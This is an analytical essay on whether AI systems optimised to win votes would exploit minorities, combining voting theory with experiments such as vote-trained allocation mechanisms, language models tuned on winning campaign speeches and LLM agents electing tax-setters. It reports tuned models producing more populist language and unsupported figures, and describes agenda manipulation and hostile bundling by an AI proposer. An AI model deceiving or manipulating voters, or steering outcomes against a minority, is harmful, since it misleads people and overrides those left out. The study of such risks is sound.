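*k* measures both how much voters care about money and how much the system knows. Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, built a model in which every voter's decision is fully determined. Voters weigh what they would gain financially from each of two parties against everything else about those parties, such as their ideology and the politicians' personalities. The parties can work out the financial gains but have imperfect information about the rest, so they assign a probability to each vote. Economists call this approach probabilistic voting.

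If better data shrank the unknown part to a fifth of its size, *k* would rise from 1 to 5 even though the voters had not changed. In the table, that changes the best plan from equality to leaving out one or two people. The advantage of excluding people completely shrinks again as prediction approaches perfection. At *k* = 20, a plan that gives three voters 25 units each and the other two 12.5 each already wins about 97% of the time. Taking the remaining 25 units from the outvoted pair adds only a little to the chance of winning, but neither objective penalizes doing so.

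*Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* (Coughlin and Nitzan, 1981) uses a formula of the same form to study two candidates who both seek votes. As Duggan describes the result, if the candidates reach an equilibrium, both offer the policy that maximizes the product of the voters' utilities. Maximizing a product strongly discourages neglecting anyone, because the product is zero if even one person has nothing. In the five-voter budget, the product is largest when everyone gets 20.

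Lindbeck and Weibull reached a similar result with a sum instead of the product. When the parties have the same beliefs about everyone's leanings, competition for selfish voters' support leads both of them to choose the distribution with the greatest total welfare, as a utilitarian government would. This happens because an extra unit is most likely to change the votes of the people who would gain most from it. Banks and Duggan, in *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections*, proved more general results for a weighted sum of welfare, in which some people's gains count for more than others'.

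These results are reassuring about vote-seeking, but they hold only when there is enough uncertainty about how people will vote. Lindbeck and Weibull could guarantee an equilibrium only if the unknown part of voters' decisions was large enough relative to the financial part. The five-voter budget meets their condition at *k* = 1 and fails it at *k* = 5. At *k* = 5, equality is still the only plan that could be an equilibrium for two vote-seeking proposers, but it isn't one, because either could gain votes by switching to a plan that pays four people. Duggan notes that such an equilibrium always disappears when voting becomes nearly predictable.

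The weights in the sum also matter. Suppose the system learns that three of the five voters are undecided, one is 90% likely to support it when both plans offer the same money, and one is only 10% likely to. Under Lindbeck and Weibull's equilibrium condition, applied to the five-voter budget at *k* = 1, each undecided voter gets about 27 units and each committed voter just under 10. Both sides propose this division, so the committed voters lose out whichever plan wins. The loyal supporter gets no more than the opponent, because money is unlikely to change either one's vote. A vote-count objective and weak responses together produced equality among identical voters, but they are not enough to protect voters the system knows are committed.

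Lindbeck and Weibull predicted from this that if the poor lean towards one party and the rich towards the other, both parties will favour the middle so much that people on middle incomes end up with the highest net incomes of all. The prediction changes if people who see little difference between the parties stay at home. The parties then court those who are undecided about whether to vote, and these may be people with strong loyalties. Who responds could therefore matter a great deal for an AI system that collects approval only from those who choose to give it.

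### When the two objectives lead to different plans

Lindbeck and Weibull also asked whether parties that maximize their chance of winning favour a smaller part of the electorate than parties that maximize votes. They found no such difference when all voters have the same probability of supporting a given party if both parties make the same offer. In large electorates, the equilibrium conditions for the two goals are also nearly the same whenever the parties are equally popular overall.

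If one party is more popular, the win-chance objective leads both parties to tilt the division towards that party's supporters. Giving a voter an extra unit improves a party's chance of winning only if that voter's ballot is decisive, which requires everyone else's votes to be tied. Such a tie is more likely when the voter supports the popular party, because the remaining electorate is then more evenly balanced than it would be without one of the party's opponents. The change of objective therefore hurts supporters of the less popular party, who were already more likely to lose the vote.

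The same mechanism is more extreme in the five-voter budget. Under the three-voter plan at *k* = 5, each favoured voter's ballot decides the result 86% of the time, while an excluded voter's ballot would decide it only 19%.

Duggan gives an example in which maximizing the chance of winning works against one person with strong feelings. Three voters choose a point on a line. One wants to move left, and the other two want to move right but care only half as much. At the midpoint, each is 50% likely to support the plan. Suppose a move to the right lowers the first voter's probability to 10% and raises the other two to 70%. (This leaves out a term in Duggan's formulas that makes large moves unpopular.) Expected votes are still 1.5, but the chance of getting at least two votes rises from 50% to about 53% because more of the support now comes from two voters whose votes are enough to win. An optimizer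 that maximizes its chance of winning therefore has a reason to make this move, while one that maximizes expected votes does not.

Minorities can do better when parties maximize their chance of winning than when they maximize votes. Laslier, in *Party objectives in the "Divide a dollar" electoral competition*, compared the two objectives in a model where two parties divide money among three groups of unequal size, any two of which form a majority. Parties that maximize votes treat everyone alike on average, while parties that maximize their chance of winning favour members of the smaller groups. A plausible reason is that if the groups have 45, 35 and 20 members, the group of 20 can complete a majority just as well as the group of 45, and there are fewer people to pay. Small groups do well here because the parties need them, but if one group had 60 members, its support alone would be enough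 to win. Laslier's (2002) finding in *How two-party competition treats minorities* that vote-maximizing parties treat groups equally also assumes that no group is a majority on its own.

The choice of objective also matters when parties compete for seats instead of individual votes. In *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, Snyder (1989) found that parties maximizing their expected number of seats can behave in qualitatively different ways from parties maximizing their probability of winning a majority.

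### A separate offer for every voter

In the probabilistic models, a slightly better offer makes a vote slightly more likely. In *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, Myerson (1993) instead assumed that every voter chooses the candidate who promises them more. Two candidates each promise a sum to every voter, subject to a fixed average. The voters are identical, so any inequality in the promises comes from the competition between the candidates.

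Any predictable plan can be beaten in this game. If one candidate promises 20 to everyone, the other can promise nothing to a few people and 21 to the rest, and win almost every vote. In a very large electorate, the only equilibrium is for both candidates to spread their promises evenly between nothing and twice the average. If the average is 20, an offer of *x* then beats the rival's offer with probability *x*/40. Up to 40 per voter, each unit of money buys the same chance of a vote wherever a candidate spends it, so neither candidate can improve on 50% of the votes. Half of the voters get less than 20 from the winner and a quarter get less than 10, even though all voters have the same needs and opinions.

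Lizzeri and Persico (2002), in *The Provision of Public Goods Under Alternative Electoral Incentives*, point out that this equilibrium is the same whether candidates maximize votes or their chance of winning. They then let candidates choose between handing out money and spending the whole budget on a public good that benefits every voter equally, such as clean air.

Suppose, in the five-voter budget, that the rival plan spends the 100 units on a public good worth 30 to each voter, or 150 in total. The optimizer can still beat it by giving three voters 33.3 each and the others nothing. The three gain a little over 3 units each, the other two lose 30 each, and the group is 50 units worse off. To avoid being beaten this way, the public good would have to be worth more than 33.3 to each voter. In Lizzeri and Persico's large electorate, where winning takes just over half the votes, its total value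 has to be more than twice its cost.

Below that level, both candidates sometimes offer the public good and sometimes offer money. How often they offer the good depends on the objective:

| Value of the public good, as a multiple of its cost | Chance that voters get it, win-chance objective | Chance that voters get it, vote-count objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 50% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 50% | 80% |
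| More than 2 | 100% | 100% |

The vote-count objective works better than the win-only objective for public goods worth much more than their cost, and worse for those worth only slightly more. If a good is worth 1.2 times its cost, a candidate can offer about 83% of voters more money than the good is worth to them, which appeals to a candidate who counts votes. If the good is worth 1.8 times its cost, the candidate can do this for at most about 56% of voters. A candidate who only wants to win is equally happy with either majority.

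When candidates hand out money, they divide it the same way under both objectives, and more unequally than in Myerson's game. A voter who is offered slightly less than the public good is worth will prefer a rival who offers the good, so that money is largely wasted. Candidates therefore make no offers in the middle of the range. If the budget averages 20 per voter and the good is worth 30, half of the voters get between 30 and 40 and the rest get between 0 and 10. The more valuable the public good, the more a candidate must offer a majority to win them away from it, and the less is left for the other voters.

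Some voting rules let a candidate win with fewer supporters, and a public good then has to be worth more before candidates are certain to offer it. A candidate who needs a majority of votes in a majority of districts can win with little more than a quarter of the electorate. Lizzeri and Persico show that candidates in such a system are certain to offer the good only if it is worth more than four times its cost. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, extended the argument to several equally serious candidates when each voter has one vote. With four candidates, the good again has to be worth more than four times its cost, because a quarter of the votes can be enough to win. An AI system whose proposal competes with three others on one ballot could also win with about a quarter of the votes, so it would have even less need to please most people.

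Lizzeri and Persico's argument requires only that candidates can make different offers to a fairly large number of groups, defined for example by place, age or profession. Governments already divide people in these ways when they design taxes and benefits, so an optimizer could pay for one group's support with another group's money without access to anyone's private data.

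## Do the losers of one vote win the next?

The best defence of majority rule is that any majority that divides a budget can be replaced by another. In the five-voter budget, suppose a plan that gives 33.3 units each to voters 1, 2 and 3 has just won. Voters 4 and 5, who got nothing, can propose 40 for voter 3 and 30 for each of themselves. Voter 3 gains almost 7 units by switching sides, so the new plan wins by three votes to two. Voters 1 and 2, who now have nothing, can then win over voter 4 by offering 36 units and keeping 32 each. The original plan beats this third one, because voters 1 and 2 prefer 33.3 to 32 and voter 3 prefers 33.3 to nothing. After three votes the group is back where it started, in what political scientists call a majority cycle.

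Any split, even an equal one, can lose to a rival plan that takes one voter's share and divides it among the others, as in Myerson's game.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller saw value in cycles, which many theorists considered a defect because it is hard to say what a majority wants if its preferences run in a circle. In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), he compared voting theory with pluralism, the school that explains democracy by competition among many groups. He found that the preference patterns pluralists credit with keeping democracies stable are essentially the ones that produce cycles. Losers who can hope to break up the majority later have a reason to keep accepting the rules. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, also denies that cycles are misfortunes.

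Anthony McGann argued in 2004 that this instability protects minorities. An excluded group can offer one of the governing parties very good terms in return for the one thing it cannot do without. A majority that foresees such offers has a reason not to leave anyone desperate. McGann pointed to countries such as the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark, where parliaments decide by simple majority with few outside checks and yet tend to govern by broad agreement. These countries also elect their parliaments proportionally and have other arrangements for sharing power, so their record is weak evidence for cycling itself. (McGann also thought that supermajority rules protect the worst-off less well, a claim for "Would a different decision rule protect the minority?")

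Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, defines a permanent loser as a voter who is on the losing side in every possible comparison between two options. If such a voter exists, the majority's preferences are exactly the reverse of that voter's ranking. One person's ranking cannot contain a cycle, so its reverse cannot either. Therefore, if the majority's preferences contain a cycle, no voter is a permanent loser.

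This guarantees only that each voter would win at least one comparison, which may never come to a vote or may be between two options the voter dislikes. Cycling does not even out the shares either. Over the three plans in the cycle above, voter 5 receives 30 units in total, while the others each receive between 65 and 73.

### What the losers need

The losers of one vote can recover in the next only if there is another vote, the decision is reversible, and the people on each side change.

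Suppose the five voters divide 100 units every year, and the three winners are drawn at random each year. A given voter then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting nothing for ten years in a row. If a single vote settles all ten budgets, that chance is 2 in 5. Each voter's expected share is 20 units a year in both cases, but losers have a chance to recover only when the votes are separate.

Some decisions cannot be reversed, whatever the next majority wants. If a town votes to flood a valley for a reservoir, the valley's residents could win every later vote and still not get their homes back. When an AI system puts an irreversible plan to a single vote, it can give 33.3 units to each of three out of five voters, and the other two have no later chance to win one of them over with a counter-offer.

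Persistent minorities can vote again later but cannot find partners. Suppose voter 3 dislikes siding with voters 4 and 5 and would need 50 extra units to make up for it. The pair must then offer more than 83.3 units, which leaves them about 8 each. If voter 3's dislike is worth more than 67 units, no offer the pair can make is enough. In other disputes there is nothing to share out. A religious minority that wants to stop a ban on its worship may have no way to compensate a majority that wants the ban for its own sake.

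When two blocs have exactly opposite rankings, everyone in the smaller bloc is a permanent loser, so by Miller's proof no cycle can arise. Permanent losers are rarer when opinions lie along a single line from left to right, because a person can lose permanently only if their favourite option is at one end and a majority's favourite is at the other.

A minority can lose every vote even when the majority keeps changing. In an example from Miller, seven voters rank four options. Six of the voters form three pairs, each with its own ranking, and these six take turns losing, so there is no permanent majority. The seventh voter ranks the options in the reverse of the majority's order and loses all six possible comparisons. Something similar can happen with the five-voter budget, since four different winning trios leave out voter 5. Changing majorities are therefore not enough to show that an AI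 system's proposals treat everyone fairly over time. One also has to check whether the same people are always left out of those majorities.

### Who makes the next proposal

Voters 4 and 5 recovered because they could make their own proposal. *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (Kalandrakis, 2004) models three legislators who divide a new dollar in every period, with the proposer chosen at random. If a proposal fails, the previous period's division applies again. In the equilibrium Kalandrakis found, each period's proposer eventually takes the whole dollar. Once one member has the whole dollar, the other two get nothing if a proposal fails, so when one of them becomes the proposer, the other has nothing to lose by voting yes.

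In this game, losers do win later, but only by becoming the proposer. *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* extends this result to larger committees, whatever each member's chance of proposing. A member who rarely gets to propose therefore rarely gets anything. People were more generous than this in the three-member experiments by Baron, Bowen and Nunnari, where most outcomes gave something to everyone. The risk in the theory applies most directly to a group that has one AI system draft every proposal.

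McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when policies vary in several respects, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Whoever chooses the order of proposals can exploit this if voters look only at the vote in front of them. Suppose the proposer in the five-voter budget wants the money for itself:

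| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| After the first vote | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| After the second vote | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 76 |
| After the third vote | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 96 |

Each proposal passes by three votes to two, and everyone who votes yes gains a unit by doing so. After three votes, the five voters have 4 units left between them.

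*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that voters who think ahead cannot stop this if there is a known final round and a single proposer controls the agenda and adapts each proposal to the last result. Suppose five voters start with 20 each. In the final round, the proposer can take everything from two of them and win the votes of the other three with a token payment each. In the round before, voters already expect that result. The two who would lose everything will accept a token, and one of the other three will accept a token on top of their 20, so the proposer can leave only one voter with about 20. With a third round, the proposer can take that as well, because the other four voters expect next to nothing either way. Three rounds are enough for a proposer to take everything in any problem of this kind under majority rule.

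The final round matters because it lets the proposer commit to stopping. If another proposal can always follow, voters may refuse a plan they like because they expect the proposer to use it as a step towards one they like less. In an example with four options, the proposer gets its favourite when there are at least three rounds and a deadline, but may get only its third choice without a deadline. An AI proposer would therefore have more power under a rule that makes the result final after a few votes than under one that always lets voters reopen the question.

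Agenda control may be weaker in practice than these theorems suggest. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller found that where voters' positions have a middle ground, an agenda setter can move outcomes towards the centre much more easily than away from it. In Ali and colleagues' model, however, a proposer can almost always get arbitrarily close to its favourite policy when there are three or more policy dimensions, though this may take many rounds. How far a real proposer could go would depend on how many votes people would accept before objecting.

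A system designed only to win votes has no particular policy to steer towards. The danger arises when its objective also includes something else, such as savings for the government that runs it, or when its operator chooses the order of the proposals.

### Packages of issues

An AI system that drafts a budget or a party platform puts many decisions into a single vote. Suppose five voters consider five items that matter equally to all of them, and each votes for the package if they back most of it:

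| Voter | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Vote on the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | for | for | for | against | against | yes |
| B | against | against | for | for | for | yes |
| C | for | for | against | for | against | yes |
| D | against | against | against | against | against | no |
| E | against | against | against | against | against | no |

The package passes three votes to two, although a majority opposes each item in it. D and E lose on all five items but would have won on all five if the group had voted on each item separately.

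A, B and C have traded votes, each accepting two unwanted items to get three wanted ones. McGann listed vote trading as one way a minority can protect what it cares about most. Here it lets three people with different wishes impose all those wishes on the other two.

Some of what D and E lose does not benefit anyone. If the proposer dropped items 2 and 5, A, B and C would each give up one item they back and avoid one they oppose, so they would be as satisfied as before. The package would still pass by three votes to two, and D and E would lose on three items instead of five. A system that scores a package only by the votes for it would give both versions the same score.

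With another vote, D and E could recover some of their losses. A package of items 1 and 2 beats the full package by four votes to one, because A and C each give up one item they want and avoid two they don't. Rejecting everything beats items 1 and 2 by three votes to two, and the full package beats rejecting everything. Packages can therefore cycle just as budgets do. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) prove in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* that when voters agree on how important each issue is, only a package that follows the majority on each issue could avoid losing to any rival. In this example that means rejecting everything, which loses to the full package, so every package loses to at least one other.

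### The price of majority support

The example is a case of Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. A group can follow the majority on every issue and still leave most voters on the losing side of most issues. Here, the group rejects all five items, and A, B and C are each outvoted on most of them.

The paradox can occur only when votes are fairly close on average. If more than half of the voters disagree with the majority on more than half of the issues, average agreement with the majority must be below three quarters, even if everyone else agrees with it on everything. Carl Wagner concluded in 1983 that the paradox cannot occur if the average majority is at least 75%. In the example, it is 64%. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) report in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* that the paradox also cannot occur if every pair of voters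 disagrees on fewer than about 41% of the issues.

In *The Price of Majority Support*, Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022) asked on how many issues a package of decisions must go against the majority to win majority support overall. They count a voter as a supporter if the voter agrees with at least half of the decisions, including decisions to reject an item. When the number of issues is odd, some package with majority support always sides with the majority on just over half of the issues, such as three out of five or 51 out of 101. In the worst case, no package with majority support sides with the majority on more issues than that.

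Overruling a 51% majority matters less than overruling a 90% majority, so they also counted how many individual opinions each package matches. In the example, rejecting everything matches 16 of the 25 opinions, the most possible. Passing only item 4 matches 15, and B, C, D and E would each agree with most of the resulting decisions. Requiring majority support therefore lowers the number of matched opinions by one, from 16 to 15. The full package also has majority support but matches only 9.

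The price can be higher for other groups. With three issues, the best supported package always matches at least five sixths as many opinions as the best package overall, and sometimes no more than that. For longer lists, Fritsch and Wattenhofer could only find a range for the guaranteed fraction:

| Number of issues | Guaranteed fraction is at least | Guaranteed fraction is at most |
|---|---|---|
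| 9 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 99 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 999 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

These figures depend on somebody looking for the most representative package. A proposer who needs only majority support could choose one that matches little more than a quarter of all opinions, because a package can pass if just over half of the voters agree with just over half of its decisions. The same arithmetic applies to Mill's parliament, in which members chosen by a quarter of the electors could pass a law.

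Majority support in this sense is also a weak form of approval. Most voters like more of the decisions than they dislike, but might still prefer another package. In a vote between passing only item 4 and rejecting everything, passing item 4 would lose, because A, D and E oppose it.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer found an efficient way to compute a package that meets the "just over half" guarantee. Deciding whether a better package exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For short lists, a computer can still check every outcome, since eleven yes-or-no issues have only 2,048 possible outcomes.

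The guarantee still holds when some issues matter more than others, as long as all voters agree on which ones. When they disagree, it can fail almost completely. Baharav and colleagues construct a case in which all voters care mostly about the same issue. Slightly more of them oppose it than favour it, but those in favour care more, so opinion weighted by how much each voter cares is in favour. Any package that includes the issue still loses, because every vote counts equally.

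### Bundling on purpose

A proposer can also choose which issues to combine. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) compares random bundles with bundles designed by a hostile agenda setter who knows everyone's views and wants the unpopular result on every issue. Random bundles did slightly more good than harm on average, and randomly splitting them into smaller bundles helped further.

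The hostile agenda setter did far better than chance. Jones and colleagues used answers from a 2020 survey of American voters to simulate 1,000 committees, each with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and eleven others. They then searched every way of dividing eleven political issues into odd-sized bundles. In every committee, some division made the majority lose on more issues than it won. The agenda setter usually got its way on seven or eight issues, and in one committee on ten.

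Some of the study's choices probably made the committees easier to manipulate. It left out the four issues with the most agreement and dropped the roughly nine in ten respondents who were neutral on any remaining issue. It also assumed that all issues matter equally, that voters do not trade votes, and that the agenda setter knows every voter's position. An AI system with good data on voters would come closer to knowing every position than a human committee chair would.

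A lopsided vote on a package doesn't prove that people like or dislike the items in it. In one example, seven voters unanimously reject a package of nine items, although seven of the items have majority support. Sorting the items by popularity doesn't reliably help either. In another example, with 13 voters and 21 items, a package of the 11 popular items gets only two votes, while a package of the 10 unpopular ones gets ten.

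Jones and colleagues recommend that a group that has collected everyone's views on every issue use them to decide each issue separately. An AI system that has enough information to design a winning package would usually have enough to do this too. In the five-item example, deciding each item separately would spare D and E completely. This method works less well when decisions depend on each other. For example, a legislature that votes separately on hiring teachers and on raising taxes may approve the hiring but reject the taxes needed to pay for it.

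## What have AI systems trained to win votes done?

Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to divide money among voters and rewarded it only for votes, so their experiment is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the theory.

### The investment game

Groups of four people played online for real money. In each round, every player received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund, keeping the rest. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and a "referee" divided it among the four. One player, the "head", received 10 coins a round. The other three, the "tails", each received the same amount, which was between 2 and 8 coins in unequal groups and 10 in equal ones. Chance decided who was the head, and nobody's income changed during the game.

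Each coin a player contributes becomes 1.6 coins, so if the referee splits the fund equally among the four players, the contributor gets back only 0.4. All four would be richer if everyone contributed, but each does better by keeping their own coins. Contributions under this rule fell from round to round. A referee who wants votes therefore has to keep people contributing as well as decide whom to favour.

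Koster and colleagues compared their system with three rules taken from political philosophy. To see how these differ, suppose the head puts in 5 of 10 coins and each tail puts in both of 2 coins, so that the fund grows to 17.6:

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Head gets | Each tail gets | Votes for the AI's mechanism against this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
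| Libertarian | 1.6 times what each player put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

### How the system learned to win votes

Koster and colleagues trained their system with simulated players because using live ones would have been slow and expensive. The simulated players were neural networks trained on records of about 4,000 pilot participants to imitate how people contributed. The system chose the division in each simulated game, and a formula predicted whether each player would vote for that division or for the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other rivals in simulation. Training adjusted the system to raise the sum of its predicted votes, a vote-count objective.

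In the pilot data, the best predictor of a person's vote was the ratio of their payout to the coins they started with, and the formula used this ratio. Poor players' votes therefore take fewer coins to win. One extra coin raises the ratio by 0.5 for a tail with 2 coins a round, but by only 0.1 for the head. A system trained to win votes can therefore gain votes by sending money to the tails, in addition to the advantage of there being three of them. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, parties similarly favour undecided voters because their votes are easier to win.

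The trained mechanism paid players roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, and almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It beat all three rivals among 2,508 new players. But its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small, and it lost to that rule in the most unequal groups, with 43.5% of the votes.

Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In groups where the head, the one rich player, had 10 coins and the tails had 4 each, more than 60% of players preferred the AI to the human referees. The human referees gave too little to tails who contributed generously, and they were less willing than the AI to give the head a low payout.

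### A plan for the three tails

To find out whether the system needed human data, Koster and colleagues trained another version, which they called the "rational mechanism", on simulated self-interested players. After each round, these players changed their contributions in whichever direction would have raised their own income. They voted by the same formula as before.

When the head was richer than the others, the rational mechanism neglected the head and paid mainly the three tails, more likely because the head's vote was too expensive than because the mechanism was trying to secure a majority. Coalition theory predicts the same plan, since three votes out of four are a majority, but the training rewarded the sum of the votes and did not use the majority threshold.

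The plan failed with real people. The heads quickly stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the tails. Groups earned less in total than they did under the original mechanism, and 421 of 736 players (57.2%) preferred the original. The result varied with the degree of inequality:

| Coins per round (head, then tails) | Votes for the original mechanism against the rational mechanism |
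|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.4% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 47.9% |

When incomes were equal, there was no rich player to neglect, and the two mechanisms did about equally well. In the two most unequal settings, the original won 156 of 292 votes, but that lead could be due to chance, and the totals include the heads' votes. In the groups with 4-coin tails, the original got 74 of 144 votes. If all 36 heads voted for it, only 38 of the 108 tails did. The overall count is therefore weak evidence that most tails voted against a plan made for them, although the loss of income is clear.

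The rational mechanism may have gone wrong because its simulated players considered only small changes to their last contribution. Such a head keeps contributing as long as one more coin returns more than one coin, even if the whole contribution loses money, while a real person notices the loss and stops. If so, the system neglected the head because it had a poor model of how people respond to neglect.

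### What the head could withhold

Neglecting the head leaves the tails worse off if the head stops contributing. Suppose the head has 10 coins, the tails have 2 each, and all four players contribute everything, so that the fund grows to 25.6. If the referee gives all of it to the tails, they get about 8.5 each. But a head who expects this keeps the 10 coins, so the fund comes to only 9.6 and each tail gets 3.2. If the referee instead gives the head just over 10, the head gains by contributing, and the tails share almost 15.6. Each then gets about 5.2, which is 2 more than without the head's contribution.

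The majority has a reason to let the head get back what it could have kept, but no more. The head's 10 coins grow by 6, and a referee who understands the game can give nearly all of those 6 to the tails.

In the reverse case, three players have 10 coins and one has 2. If the poor player stops contributing, the fund falls from 51.2 to 48, and each rich player loses at most 0.4 coins. A player with no coins has nothing to withhold, so the other three lose nothing by leaving that player out. The protection depends on how much the minority contributes, so it is weakest for the people likely to need it most.

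Withholding also has to be possible. The heads in this game could keep their coins without penalty, but the players in Kim and Lim's experiment on losses could not opt out, and neither can most taxpayers.

The timing of the vote also matters. The players in Koster and colleagues' study voted after ten rounds under each mechanism, when the tails had already seen the fund shrink. If they had voted on a description of the two mechanisms, many might have chosen the one that appeared to give them more.

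The original mechanism was itself hard on people who contributed little. In the game, everyone could contribute, so a low contribution was a choice. A government using the same rule would treat someone too ill to work like someone who preferred not to, unless it could tell them apart.

### Why this was not a test of majority tyranny

When real people voted on the finished mechanisms in these experiments, the minority was always a single rich player. Koster and colleagues argued that majority tyranny was a less pressing problem in their game because, as in real income distributions, the disadvantaged outnumbered the advantaged. That reasoning is fair for income but does not extend to disability, language or religion. Their pilot data included 300 games in which players had 10, 9, 8 and 3 coins, so the virtual players had learned partly from groups with one poor member.

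After the vote, a lottery rather than majority rule chose the mechanism for the last four rounds, and each mechanism's chance equaled its share of the votes. A mechanism with three votes out of four had a 75% chance, and a fourth vote made it certain. This gave players no reason to misreport their preferences. It also made maximizing votes the same as maximizing the chance of winning, because every vote added 25 percentage points. The experiment therefore cannot show how the system would treat a fourth player if three votes were enough to win.

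Koster and colleagues acknowledged that their method, if used generally and without further innovation, could favour a majority's preferences over a minority's. They suggested changing the objective to counter this, much as laws protect minorities, and mentioned hard or soft constraints that encourage fairness or protect particular groups, but they did not try any of these. They also said that they were not arguing for government by AI, and that elected people should decide which policies to adopt.

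### Popular and productive mechanisms

*HCMD-zero* (2022) presents a more general version of the method. This version also imitates human players and uses people's preferences between mechanisms as the reward, without assuming what the players are trying to achieve. In an investment game, new participants preferred the resulting mechanism to a baseline that had already done well.

Voters do not always prefer the mechanism that makes the group richest. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an AI system allocated a shared resource that depended on players giving some of it back. The system generated a large surplus, but players clearly preferred a rival rule. A developer who trained only on votes would have discarded the productive system. In Koster and colleagues' game, by contrast, the mechanism that got more votes than the rational mechanism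 also produced more income. The need to keep a group productive restrains a vote-seeking system only where voters notice its effect on productivity and vote accordingly.

### Winning votes with speeches

Language models can also seek votes with words instead of money. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave a model the biography of a candidate for the US Congress and asked for a short campaign speech that stayed faithful to it. The model wrote two versions, and another language model played 20 voters, who each chose one. El and Zou then tuned the first model on the version that most voters chose. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

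El and Zou's method rewarded winning each contest, so a speech that won by 11 votes to 9 had the same effect on the training as one that won by 20 to 0. Koster and colleagues instead rewarded every vote.

The tuned models' speeches won between 52.4% and 54.9% of the votes against speeches from the same models before tuning. More of them also contained populist language or figures that the biography did not support, which El and Zou called disinformation:

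| Share of speeches | Before tuning | Tuned on winning speeches | Tuned on comments as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist language, Qwen model | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Populist language, Llama model | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Unsupported figures, Qwen model | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Unsupported figures, Llama model | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

El and Zou emphasize the relative increases, which were up to 12.5% for populism and 26.8% for disinformation. In absolute terms, populist language appeared in one to three more speeches per hundred, and unsupported figures appeared in one or two more.

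Neither measure captures hostility to minorities. El and Zou tested for populism by asking a language model whether a speech used charged populist language, and gave "take back", "fight for the people" and "the system is broken" as examples. This test could flag a promise to fight for the people against cuts to disability benefits and miss a calmly worded attack on immigrants. In their example, the tuned models wrote about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which is hostile to political opponents. They treat populism as harmful partly because it can portray minority groups as corrupt, but they did not count how often the speeches did this.

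The finding on populism is more robust than the one on unsupported figures. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Populist language rose by an average of 19% in relative terms, more than in the original experiment, while the average change in unsupported figures was zero.

Real voters might not respond the same way, since the original audience included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou tested only their sales pitches on real people, who preferred the tuned model's version 56% of the time. They left differences between groups of voters to future work, so the extra votes could have come from all groups or from a majority at a minority's expense. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for winning can change what it tells voters. But the speeches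 imposed no costs on anybody, so it does not test how such a model would treat the people who vote against it.

### Elections among language models

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models acted as both voters and policymakers. Each model played a worker with a set level of skill and a personality, and decided how much to work. Every simulated year, the workers elected one of themselves by majority to set the tax rates. The candidates published their reasoning and proposed rates before the vote.

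In a simulated society of three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third was about 25% worse off. Karten and colleagues call this a textbook case of majority tyranny. The simulation returned all tax revenue to the workers in equal shares, so the two allies could favour themselves only through the tax rates. But some of the gap may have come from differences in skill. A better test would compare how the same worker fared under the coalition's tax rates and under rates that no coalition had chosen.

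In a society of 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year. Overall welfare jumped when a leader found good tax rates and drifted when a leader chose poor ones. A larger group has more possible majorities, which makes it harder for one pair to stay in charge. But the same people can keep losing even when the leader changes, as Miller's example of seven voters showed.

One candidate's published reasoning resembled coalition theory. The candidate proposed lower rates on middle incomes to please company founders, paid for by a tax increase on incomes above $1 million. It expected teachers not to object and the plan to sound fair to the median voter. The simulation's rules did not include these tactics. The candidate chose the tax increase because it would lose few votes, though many people would support such a tax on its merits.

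*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested five language model agents that shared a fishery, wrote laws as short computer programs, and voted on them. A law could punish overfishing, move resources between agents, or remove an agent from the group. In one version, fishing alone could not support all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down.

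Despite this reluctance, the agents did sacrifice others as well as themselves, while expressing ethical concerns. The researchers could also steer how willing the agents were to make these sacrifices, so a member in danger of removal could not rely on their reluctance.

### Do language models build the smallest majority?

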